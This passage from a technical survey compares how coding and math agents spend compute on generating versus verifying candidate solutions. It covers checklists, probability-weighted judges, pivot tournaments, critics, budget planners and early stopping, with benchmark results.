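| Model judges each patch directly | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
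| Checklist | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |
| Perfect selector | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

The checklist beat direct judgment by 3.5 and 4.0 points, so exploring the repository helped. It also beat the agent's tests by 5 to 7 points, but those tests came from a single generated file and didn't include the repository's existing tests, which helped R2E-Gym's hybrid a lot.

The models that checked the patches were also much stronger than the models that wrote them. A developer who can pay for 30 turns of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every issue could have it fix the bug instead. The results are therefore better evidence about how to use a strong verifier than about whether a generator should spend its own budget on checking.

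Like generated tests, checklists can be too strict. The developers' fixes scored above 0.8 on average, but lost marks where a checklist required edits to specific lines. For patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 rated 54% of the failed checklist items as useful criticism, such as a missed edge case, and the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or inconsistent with the issue.

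### Taking the score from the model's probabilities

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve checking by spending more compute on it, without training or exploration. Their verifier reads the records of two rollouts side by side and rates each one. In most experiments, it runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, inexpensive model.

Ordinary judges give too many ties. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, a judge using whole-number scores gave both rollouts the same score in 27% of comparisons.

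The fix uses the probabilities that a language model already assigns to every possible next token before it writes a score. Suppose the model puts 60% on a score of 5 and 40% on 4 for one rollout, and 90% and 10% for another. A normal judge reports 5 for both. The expected scores, which weight each possible score by its probability, are 4.6 and 4.9, so the second rollout ranks higher.

For a scale with G levels, the full score of a rollout is

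R = average over C criteria and K repeats of [p(1)·v(1) + p(2)·v(2) + … + p(G)·v(G)]

where p(g) is the probability of level g and v(g) is its value. The formula offers three ways to use more compute or detail: a finer scale, more repeats and more criteria. For coding agents, the three criteria are whether the rollout meets every requirement of the task, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. Kwok and colleagues measured how often the verifier gave the successful rollout a higher score than the failed one:

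| What they increased | Pairwise accuracy before | Pairwise accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Score levels, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeats, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Criteria, from any one to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

A finer scale takes almost no extra compute, because it changes only how software reads the model's output. Adding repeats or criteria requires more model calls.

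One example shows how finer scoring can help distinguish a successful rollout from a failed one. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The failed agent stopped waiting, ran the original query on an altered copy of the database, and used that output for the comparison. Gemini identified the flaw but described it mildly. In 100 repeated judgments on a 1–5 scale, the successful rollout scored higher 12 times and tied 88 times. With expected scores, it ranked higher 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-level scale.

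The benefit is smaller than the jump from 12 to 77 suggests, because a system that has to submit a patch would have to break the ties. If it broke them by coin flip, the ordinary judge would be right about 56 times in 100.

### Comparing fewer pairs

Comparing candidates two at a time gets expensive. A pool of N candidates has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 candidates need 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce this with a method they call the Probabilistic Pivot Tournament:

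1. Put the candidates in a random ring and compare each one with its two neighbors. This takes N comparisons. Every candidate appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any preference the model has for one position.
2. Take the k candidates with the best results so far as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. Submit the candidate with the best average result.

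A comparison doesn't produce a simple win or loss. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability that candidate i is better than candidate j is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

and each candidate's result is its average over all its comparisons. The total number of comparisons is at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2. For a fixed number of pivots, this grows in proportion to N instead of N². With 20 candidates and three pivots, it comes to 74 at most.

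Kwok and colleagues tested the tournament on 20 rollouts per task from Terminal-Bench V2:

| Method | Comparisons, all tasks together | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single rollout | 0 | 52.6% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

The tournament with one pivot makes a fifth as many comparisons as comparing every pair and gets 89% of the improvement. Comparing every pair adds another 1.6 points, which is one or two tasks out of 89.

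On SWE-bench Verified, the pool held three candidate patches per task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models averaged 76.1%, and at least one of the patches was correct on 84.4% of tasks. The verifier's picks scored 78.2%, which closed about a quarter of the gap between those two figures. Submitting the patch from Claude, the best single model, every time would have scored 76.8%, or seven fewer of the 500 tasks than the verifier's picks.

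With three candidates, the ring already covers every pair, so the tournament saves no comparisons. The verifier evaluated each pair eight times on each of three criteria, which makes 24 evaluations per pair and 72 per task, each covering two full rollouts. Gemini 2.5 Flash is inexpensive and caching would reduce the bill further, but the verifier still processed far more text than if it had read each rollout once.

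The method closed more of the gap between score and coverage on Terminal-Bench V2. With five rollouts per task from GPT-5.5, it raised the score from 83.1% to 86.5%, a gain of about three tasks. Coverage was 92.1%, so the method closed 38% of the gap.

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested the method on rollouts that Kwok and colleagues released for a later version of the benchmark. Only 36 of the 89 tasks had both successful and failed rollouts, so only those tasks test a selector. With GPT-5.6-luna writing scores as text, the method chose correctly on 24 of the 36. The best published result for the method, which used token probabilities from DeepSeek V4 Flash, corresponds to about 28. Sun and colleagues' own verifier got 30, but it runs commands in the environment the agent left behind, so it isn't execution-free. They also counted a task as solved if any candidate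 tied for first was correct, which may inflate the score of a method that leaves ties.

Sun and colleagues also point out that the scores in their retest were bunched together. Of 180 candidates, 139 scored between 0.45 and 0.55, and on 14 of the 36 tasks the top two were less than 0.02 apart. The formula for P probably causes some of this bunching. The rescaled scores can differ by at most 1, so P always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and averaging pulls the results closer to 0.5. Bunched scores can still be in the right order, but with gaps this small, a little randomness in the model's answers can change which patch ranks first.

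### One pool of patches, many ways to judge it

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the selector by using the same pool of patches in every experiment. The pool held eight patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified, all written by GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. Picking a patch at random solved 68.4% of tasks, and 79.0% of tasks had at least one correct patch in the pool. GPT-5.4 nano also judged the patches, using only the issue and the patches themselves.

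They combined three parts:

- A critic reads one patch and says whether it fixes the issue. It does this five times per patch.
- A gate removes any patch that the critic never accepted.
- A comparator reads two patches. It first states what is probably causing the bug, then checks which patch addresses that cause with fewer side effects. It sees each pair in both orders, and a patch wins only if the comparator picks it both times.

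The system submits the patch that wins the most pairwise comparisons. The comparator alone scored 75.8% with five votes per pair, and adding the gate raised this to 76.4%. A stricter gate, which kept only patches that the critic accepted all five times, scored 76.0% because it rejected some correct patches.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues calculate that the system recovered 78% of the headroom, measured from a separate single run that scored 67.0%. Measured from the pool's average score, the figure is 75%. Both are well above the half that test-based selectors typically recover. On 89% of the tasks the system still failed, none of the eight patches was correct, so better judging could not have helped. Generating many more patches with the same model would not have helped much either, since doubling the pool to 16 raised coverage only to 79.2%.

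Results were weaker with other generators. The next table shows results for the comparator alone, with three votes per pair, on pools of eight patches from four models. The similarity rule, which needs no judge, picks the patch whose text is most like the others.

| Generator | Random pick | Similarity rule | Comparator | Coverage | Headroom recovered by the comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
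| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

On Gemma's patches, the similarity rule and submitting the shortest patch (62.8%) both did better than the comparator. But submitting the shortest patch is risky in general, since it scored 29.4% on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's pool, far below a random pick. Kozuchi's preference for short patches was safer because it applied only to patches that the tests had ranked equal.

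The critic can also fail completely to separate correct patches from wrong ones. When Qwen3.6-27B acted as the critic, it accepted 94% of correct patches and 96% of wrong ones. By the odds formula for the precision ceiling, filtering at those rates slightly lowers the share of correct patches in the pool. Comparing two patches avoids one cause of this failure, since a judge that would accept both must still pick the better one. The same study found a similar contrast on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems. As the pool grew from two answers to eight, the share of problems on which the critic gave several answers the same top score rose from 56% to 93%, while the comparator still recovered 77% to 80% of the headroom.

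Models seem worse at choosing among their own attempts when the tasks are of several kinds. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, built a benchmark of 496 tasks in coding, web search, reasoning and tool use. The agent has all the tools at once, and nobody tells it which kind of task it faces. It makes several attempts, then chooses one answer by majority vote or by judging the attempts itself. More attempts raised coverage but did not consistently improve the accuracy of the chosen answers. Only 50 of the tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, so the result is limited evidence about patches in particular. It does suggest that GPT-5.4 nano succeeded partly because its comparator prompt was written specifically for bug fixes.

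### What the second, fourth and sixteenth check add

Two of these experiments repeated the same check many times on fixed candidates, which shows how quickly repetition stops helping. In the first, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare pairs of rollouts from Terminal-Bench V2 and score them from 1 to 10. The model's token probabilities aren't available, so Gemini 2.5 Flash read GPT-5.5's reasoning and supplied the expected scores. The published accuracy counts ties as mistakes, so the third column below recalculates it as if a coin flip settled each tie.

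| Checks per pair | Whole-number scores | Whole-number scores, ties settled by coin flip | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 78.4% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

When ties are broken by a coin flip, whole-number and expected scores are equally accurate, and going from one check to 16 adds about one point. The second check adds roughly 0.4 points of that, and the next two add 0.2 to 0.5. The published figures show larger gains, with 4.2 points from 16 checks using whole-number scores and another 2 to 5 from expected scores. Breaking ties accounts for about 3 of the 4.2 points and for the whole advantage of expected scores.

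The second experiment measured solved tasks and cost. It used GPT-5.4 nano's pool of eight patches, which cost $0.90 per task to generate, and varied the number of votes per pair:

| Votes per pair | Cost of judging, per task | Tasks solved | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | $0 | 68.4% | 0% |
| 1 | $0.07 | 75.5% | 67% |
| 3 | $0.21 | 76.2% | 73% |
| 5 | $0.34 | 76.2% | 73% |
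| 15 | $0.96 | 75.9% | 71% |

The first vote on each pair takes less compute in total than generating one more patch, and it accounts for seven of the eight points that the best selector gained. The second and third votes together add 0.7 points and take slightly more compute than one patch. Further votes bring no improvement. Fifteen votes per pair took more compute than generating all eight patches, and the selector solved one or two fewer tasks than it did with three. That drop could easily be chance, but it fits the earlier result that repeated votes only reinforce the judge's usual choice, even when that choice is wrong.

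Asking a model to judge by a new criterion improves its accuracy more than asking the same question again. In Kwok and colleagues' tests, using three criteria instead of one raised pairwise accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, about as much as repeating the same question 16 times.

Letting the judge read the repository also helps. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B compare its own patches, first from the patch text alone and then with access to the repository. Pairwise accuracy rose from 54% to 59%, and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6% with no new patches, but each judgment took much longer.

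Raising a comparator's accuracy by five percentage points can greatly reduce the number of votes it needs. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use a standard bound under which a majority of r votes is wrong with probability at most exp(−2rσ²), if the votes are independent and each is right with probability 1/2 + σ. To guarantee an error below 10% on a pair, a comparator that is right 54% of the time would need about 720 votes, while one that is right 59% of the time would need about 140. Real votes are far from independent, so the weaker comparator might never reach that error rate.

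## Which wins when both have the same budget?

Most experiments so far compare selectors on the same pool of patches, without counting the compute used for checking. Few studies include that compute in the budget, and most of those are about mathematics.

### Majority voting against checking in mathematics

In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared two ways for a language model to spend a fixed amount of compute per problem. One way was to spend it all on generating solutions and take a majority vote over the final answers. The other was to generate fewer solutions and check each one several times, working through its steps before ending with "yes" or "no". The model then submitted the solution with the highest average probability of "yes".

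They measured compute as

cost = S(1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. This is the budget formula from earlier in different letters, with λ as the cost ratio. A majority vote has V = 0, so it costs S. The main verifier could write twice as many tokens as a solution contains, so λ was 2.

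In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote solutions to 128 problems from the MATH dataset, and a copy of the same model, fine-tuned on examples of checking written by GPT-4o, checked them. With 32 checks per solution, checking matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions but about 16 times the compute, because a solution with 32 checks takes 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one. Across the splits between solutions and checks that Singhi and colleagues tried, checking needed 8 times the compute to match voting. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and checking took 128 times the compute to beat voting's best score by 3.8%.

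Other models and problem sets gave the same pattern, with voting ahead at low budgets and checking ahead at high ones:

| Model and problems | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
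| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | – | 2.5% | 256× |

AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and its problems are much harder than most in MATH. Checking helps most on hard problems, where right answers are often too rare to win a vote. On the hardest level of MATH, checking's relative gain over voting reached 30%.

Verifier quality also matters a lot. The fine-tuned verifier matched the score of the same model with only a prompt while using up to 16 times less compute. Most settings needed at least 32 checks per solution for good results, which suggests that single verdicts were unreliable.

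Singhi and colleagues then worked out how a system that checks its solutions should divide a growing budget. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is total compute. With ten times the compute, a system should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B, so for all three models the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution.

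### Verifiers that only output a score

The verifiers above are *generative*, meaning they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A *discriminative* verifier reads a solution once and outputs a score. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared the two at equal compute on AIME 2025.

The generator had 32 billion parameters and the discriminative verifier had 1.5 billion. The verifier read only the final write-up of each solution, not the generator's long reasoning. Scoring 32 solutions took 2% of the compute used to generate them. Heimdall, a generative verifier built from the same model as the generator, took about 155% of the generation compute to check each solution once.

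The small verifier was no use by itself:

| How the answer is chosen from 32 solutions | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| Single solution | 51.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% |
| Highest score | 60.8% |
| Vote weighted by the scores | 68.8% |
| Average score with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% |

Submitting the highest-scoring solution did worse than ignoring the scores and voting, because a few wrong solutions score very high. The last method guards against this. For an answer that n of the N solutions give, it computes

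average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

and submits the answer with the highest result. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times.

Heimdall does best when it checks each solution twice, but even then it overtakes the small verifier only above 2.2 × 10^16 operations per problem. That budget is enough for about 34 solutions scored by the small verifier, or about nine that Heimdall checks twice. On a single processor, Heimdall takes the lead at 22.5 minutes. The small verifier's largest lead, 15.3%, is at 13.8 minutes, when there is time for Heimdall to check only one or two solutions, which leaves almost nothing to choose from.

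A larger verifier can still be worth the extra compute per call if the system calls it less often. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers that prune partial mathematics solutions. At high budgets, with total compute held equal, a 7-billion-parameter verifier called at every second step beat a 1.5-billion-parameter one called at every step. The larger verifier gave poor results at low budgets. Using the compute for more branches instead of a larger verifier improved results little.

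A small scorer can also select which steps a compute-heavy verifier checks. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, Qu (2026) uses one to rank possible next steps in a MATH solution and sends only the top few to the verifier. This beat majority voting and best-of-N selection at the same generation budget, with 44% fewer verifier calls.

### How repair differs

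In repair, voting is a weaker alternative to checking, because patches rarely match and a vote over them gains little. Checking can also cost less than it did for Singhi and colleagues, whose checks each used as many tokens as one or two solutions. Reading a finished rollout might cost a customer about 0.3 times as much as generating it. At that price, 32 checks would multiply the cost of a candidate by about 11, compared with 65 if each check used two solutions' worth of tokens. A repair system can also run the project's existing tests, which takes machine time but no tokens.

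*Kimi-Dev* (2025) shows that the result depends on how well the alternative to checking works. The system writes patches and tests separately, then uses the test results to choose a patch. On SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 48.0% with one patch and one test to 60.4% with 40 of each. Three patches with three tests beat a majority vote over 40 patches. Checking used 37 fewer patches, so leaving aside machine time, it would still have won if each test had taken as much compute to write as 12 patches. In mathematics, by contrast, majority voting won at low budgets.

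But a developer who generates 40 patches wouldn't normally choose among them by vote. The harder comparison is between many lightly checked patches and fewer heavily checked ones, and there is little direct evidence on it. *Kimi-Dev* increased patches and tests together, so its curve can't separate their effects. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) varied the number of patches but kept the number of generated tests at 40. The R2E-Gym experiment described earlier varied patches and tests separately, but only from a single starting point. A proper answer would need results for a grid of patch counts and check counts, with the compute recorded for each combination.

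Han and colleagues' results allow an indirect comparison between LatentSift and the original workflow, in which a second model reads every rollout. LatentSift uses fewer tokens, so the same budget buys it a larger pool:

| Agent | Tokens per task | LatentSift with 16 candidates | Candidates the original workflow can afford | Its score (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 1.24 million | 60.1% | 10 | 57.7% |
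| R2EGym-32B | 0.67 million | 47.7% | 10 | 45.5% |
| CWM | 1.16 million | 54.2% | 11 | 53.5% |

The estimates in the last column are interpolated between published scores for 8 and 12 candidates. For R2EGym-32B and CWM, they also assume that generating a rollout takes about as many tokens as reading it, as it does for DeepSWE-Preview.

On these figures, the larger pool with the lighter filter wins by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The lead depends on the verifier and on how the budget counts tokens. With DeepSWE-Preview's better verifier, the original workflow would trail by only about 0.8 points on R2EGym-32B. If reading a rollout counts 0.3 times as much as generating it, the original workflow could generate about 13 candidates with DeepSWE-Preview within the budget, and its deficit there would shrink to about 1.4 points.

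A verifier that uses more compute per patch may do better once a lighter one has stopped improving with more patches. The generative verifier in *SWE-World* predicts a test report before giving its verdict. With eight candidates, it beat two verifiers that output only a score by almost nine points. The comparison doesn't count the tokens spent on the extra text. But one of the score-only verifiers, R2E-Gym's, had already leveled off, so spending those tokens on more patches for it would probably not have closed the gap.

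### Planning the split from a pilot

If the best split depends on the generator, the verifier and the prices, a developer could measure them and calculate it. Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT that does this in four steps:

1. Take a set of tasks with known answers, generate several candidates for each (usually 32), and record which ones are correct and which ones the verifier accepts.
2. Estimate how the solve rate varies across tasks, how often the verifier is wrong, and how far different generators and repeated checks share mistakes.
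3. Use the success formula to predict the result of every plan that fits the budget. A plan sets which generators to use, how many candidates to draw from each, and how many times to check them.
4. Use the plan with the highest prediction on new tasks.

In the experiments with language-model judges, one judge call uses as much compute as generating one answer. A budget of 64 generations therefore covers 32 answers judged once each, or six answers judged nine times each. When the verifier is a set of tests, checking uses none of this budget.

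Iyengar measured each rule by its *regret*, the number of percentage points by which it falls short of the best plan in hindsight. The planner learned from half the tasks and had to choose for the other half. The figures are averages over a range of budgets:

| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, public tests | MATH-500, model judges | GPQA, model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
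| Strongest model only | 12.35 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Equal mix of all models | 16.73 | 2.33 | – | – |
| Most accurate model per unit of cost | 19.81 | 3.74 | – | – |
| Rule with Singhi's exponents | 11.95 | – | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| One judge call per answer | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Nine judge calls per answer were never the best choice, even on GPQA, where they had raised success by up to 4.8 points when the number of answers stayed fixed. Once the extra calls count against the budget, they leave room for too few answers. Always using a single call loses almost nothing on MATH-500, where the judges repeat one another's mistakes, but it loses 2.58 points on GPQA, where three or five calls are better at some budgets.

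The large losses on MATH come from the choice of model. One answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model uses about as much of the budget as eight from the 8-billion one. With a budget of four, a rule that always uses the larger model can't generate even one answer and submits nothing, while the planner takes three answers from the smaller model and solves 36% of the problems. Iyengar's version of the rule with Singhi's exponents always uses the best generator, so it fails there for the same reason, and its 11.95 points are not evidence against the exponents.

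Which simple rule works can also depend on prices. On CodeContests, using only the strongest model is the best plan if every model costs the same per token, but it loses 0.9 points if the price is proportional to the model's size.

The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to put the plans in the right order. If it is ten points too optimistic about every plan, it still picks the best one. In general,

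regret ≤ (error in the forecast for the chosen plan) − (error in the forecast for the best plan)

where an error is the forecast minus the true result. On MATH, the largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, but the average regret was 0.54. Ignoring shared mistakes does more harm, since it affects some plans more than others. When the planner treated all errors as independent, its regret on MATH tripled to 1.69.

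The budget in these tests doesn't include the pilot. A pilot with 32 rollouts per issue on a few hundred issues would take thousands of agent runs, and a developer would have to repeat it after switching generators. Running a pilot makes sense for a company that handles a steady stream of similar bugs, but it makes little sense for someone with ten bugs to fix.

### How strict should the verifier be?

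Iyengar's experiment on software repair used 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with 22 rollouts for each from R2E-Gym's 32-billion-parameter agent. R2E-Gym's verifier had estimated the probability that each rollout's patch was correct. For pools of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rollouts, the planner chose whether to use the verifier and, if so, whether to accept patches with a probability above 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The system then submitted one of the accepted patches at random.

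The best setting depended on the number of rollouts. With one rollout, the planner used no verifier, because a verifier rejects some correct patches and there would be no other patch to use instead. With two it used a lenient pass mark, and with four or more a stricter one, because if the verifier rejects one correct patch, a larger pool usually contains another.

| How the pass mark is set | Regret, in points |
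|---|---|
| Planner, with error rates that vary by issue | 0.33 |
| Planner, choosing its own model of the verifier | 0.56 |
| Planner, with the same error rates for every issue | 2.36 |
| Always 0.5 | 2.62 |
| No verifier | 3.58 |

The planner has to account for the verifier being more lenient on easy issues. When it used the same error rates for all issues, it wrongly chose the strictest pass mark for pools of 16 and did little better than a fixed mark of 0.5.

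This experiment varies how strict the verifier is but not how much checking it does. The verifier reads each rollout once whether the pass mark is 0.3 or 0.7, so changing the mark uses no extra compute. The experiment also compares plans with the same number of rollouts and ignores the tokens saved by the plan without a verifier. The results therefore don't show whether a developer should use extra compute for another rollout or another check.

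Submitting the highest-scoring patch avoids the problem, and it beat every fixed pass mark in pools of two or more patches. A system that generates patches one at a time still needs a pass mark to decide when to stop.

### Stopping early and sharing the savings

Stopping at the first accepted candidate doesn't lower the success rate, so a system can stop there and save the rest of the budget or spend it on other tasks. Iyengar simulated both options on CodeContests, using the public tests as the verifier and the measured solve and error rates for each problem.

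| Budget per task | Fixed plan | Stop at the first accepted program | Budget used when stopping | Stop, and give savings to unsolved tasks | Same, and re-plan after each rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.90% | 2.82% | 95% | 2.98% | 3.16% |
| 16 | 7.14% | 6.90% | 93% | 7.16% | 7.82% |
| 64 | 11.04% | 10.91% | 85% | 11.68% | 11.61% |
| 256 | 15.31% | 15.21% | 75% | 16.03% | 16.03% |

Stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget at almost the same success rate. The savings were larger at higher budgets, where more tasks had an accepted program well before the budget ran out.

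The last column shows results for a more elaborate policy. After each rejection, the system revises its estimate of how likely each model is to solve that task, then gives the next attempt to the task and model with the best chance of producing a correct, accepted program per unit of budget. With savings shared across tasks, this policy beat the fixed plan by 0.56 points on average and did about as well as the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight. Most of that gain came from stopping and sharing, and the revised estimates helped mainly at small budgets.

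These gains are small because no model solves most of the CodeContests tasks, no matter how much extra budget those tasks receive. Repair agents solve a larger share of their tasks, so they could save more. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) tested early stopping on SWE-bench Verified, using a trained critic to score each rollout. The system accepted the first rollout that scored above 0.5, up to a limit of eight. Its solve rate was 17.7 percentage points higher than picking a rollout at random, and it used 1.35 rollouts on average, 83% fewer than generating all eight. A critic trained only on whether rollouts had succeeded made similar gains but needed 1.76 rollouts.

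The 83% figure is too high for ordinary use because it omits the tokens the critic uses and comes from a test that included only issues where some rollouts succeed and others fail. On an issue the agent can't solve, a good critic rejects every patch, so the system generates all eight.

*FC-SWE* (2026) gives an idea of how many tokens repeated attempts use when unsolvable issues are included. An agent worked on 500 tasks and tried again each time the benchmark's own check rejected its patch, so it had a perfect verifier that used no tokens. With a limit of 11 attempts, it made 6.1 on average. It used about 14.5 million tokens per task, 44% fewer than the about 26 million it would have used if it had always made all 11.

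Sampling more attempts brings diminishing returns even when checking is perfect and uses no compute. The untrained model solved 27.9% of the tasks with one attempt, 36.3% with up to two and 61.1% with up to 11. Allowing a second attempt took about 0.2 million tokens per task for each percentage point gained, while allowing an eleventh took about 1.6 million.

A system can also stop a rollout early. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tested this on agents that run tests as they work. In the SWE-agent software, about two thirds of the cost came after the tests first passed. Stopping there saved 59.9% of the cost but lowered the success rate by 5.4 points. Waiting until the tests had passed twice saved 54.2% and lowered the success rate by 2.8 points. With the second rule, a developer could run 2.2 shortened rollouts for the cost of one full rollout. If a selector gained more than 2.8 points from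 the extra candidates, the success rate would be higher than with one full rollout.

But early stopping can cut off useful work. Between the first passing test and the end of the run, SWE-agent corrected 24 wrong patches and broke only three correct ones. The simpler mini-SWE-agent left its patch unchanged after the first pass in 80% of runs, so stopping there risked losing fewer fixes.

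## Does checking pay more during the work than at the end?

A selector that works on finished patches can't beat coverage, and it runs only after the system has spent the compute to generate every candidate. A verifier can also run earlier, either to compare possible next actions before the agent carries one out or to judge a patch and send the agent back to repair it. Both uses can lead to a correct patch that wasn't in the pool, so they can raise the solve rate above the pool's coverage.

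Suppose an agent has to get three decisions right to fix a bug: which file to edit, what is causing it and how to fix it. It gets each one right 80% of the time, so a rollout succeeds 51% of the time. A verifier that sees one right and one wrong option picks the right one 70% of the time.

| Method | Success | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| One rollout | 51% | None |
| Two rollouts, verifier picks a patch | 61% | A full rollout |
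| Two options at each decision, verifier picks one | 64% | Three actions |

The early checks do slightly better with much less work, because a second rollout repeats everything, including the decisions the first one got right. With a perfect verifier, the last two figures would be 76% and 88%.

This example overstates the benefit of early checking, though. It assumes that the verifier is as accurate on an action as on a finished patch, but nobody can run tests on a decision to open a file. It also assumes that the system can identify which three of the 40 or so steps matter.

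### SWE-Verifier's gate and selector

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, built a verifier that tries to find the steps that matter. It is a small model with 4 billion parameters, and it works alongside a much larger one that does the repair:

1. The agent proposes its next action, and the verifier scores it. This is the gate.
2. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.2, the agent carries out the action.
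3. If the score is lower, the agent samples alternatives, for a total of three candidate actions.
4. The verifier, now acting as the selector, scores each candidate by predicting what it will do to the repository and how much progress it will make. The agent carries out the valid action with the highest score.

In the most accurate version, the verifier writes a short list of criteria for the action, then scores the action in a separate call.

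The training data starts with 500 successful rollouts by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, Zou and colleagues sampled five possible actions from weaker and stronger models. They dropped near-duplicates, ran the remaining actions from the same starting point and recorded the results. GPT-5.6 then used those results to score the actions. The small model learned from 30,000 labeled actions at 6,000 steps to predict the scores without seeing the results. These labels are more precise than the ones used to train the OpenHands critic, which marked down even the sensible actions in a failed rollout.

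Zou and colleagues tested the method on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They compared it with checking every step and with choosing among three finished rollouts using LLM-as-a-Verifier, Kwok and colleagues' scoring method. Costs are relative to one ordinary rollout.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
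| Choice among three rollouts | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
| Every step, judged by the agent's own model | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, judged by the small model | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, small model before training | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Selected steps, small model after training | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |
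| Perfect choice among three rollouts | 82.20% | 3.00 | 80.60% | 3.00 |

On MiniMax-M2.7, the trained verifier compared alternatives at 3.43% of steps, or between one and two steps per rollout. It raised the resolution rate by 1.73 points, or about nine tasks, and increased the cost by 9%. Choosing among three rollouts raised the rate by 0.38 points and increased the cost by 250%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two methods tied on resolution rate, but choosing among rollouts cost almost four times as much.

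The gains are small compared with the variation between runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, the gain is about 1.8 standard errors on MiniMax-M2.7 and 2.5 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Zou and colleagues chose the threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 tasks from the same benchmark, which may have raised the gain on that model. They used a fixed threshold of 0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so that result is the cleaner test. All four versions of the method they tested beat the baseline on both models, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

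Training mainly saves compute by making the model ask for alternatives less often. The untrained model solved almost as many tasks on MiniMax-M2.7, but it asked for alternatives at 12.61% of steps.

The method that chose among finished rollouts was also a weak baseline. It recovered 6% of the headroom on MiniMax-M2.7 and 21% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the better selectors in earlier sections recovered about half. If a selector recovered half the headroom here, choosing among three rollouts would score about 78.8% on MiniMax-M2.7 and 76.6% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both scores would be higher than SWE-Verifier's but would take at least three times the compute.

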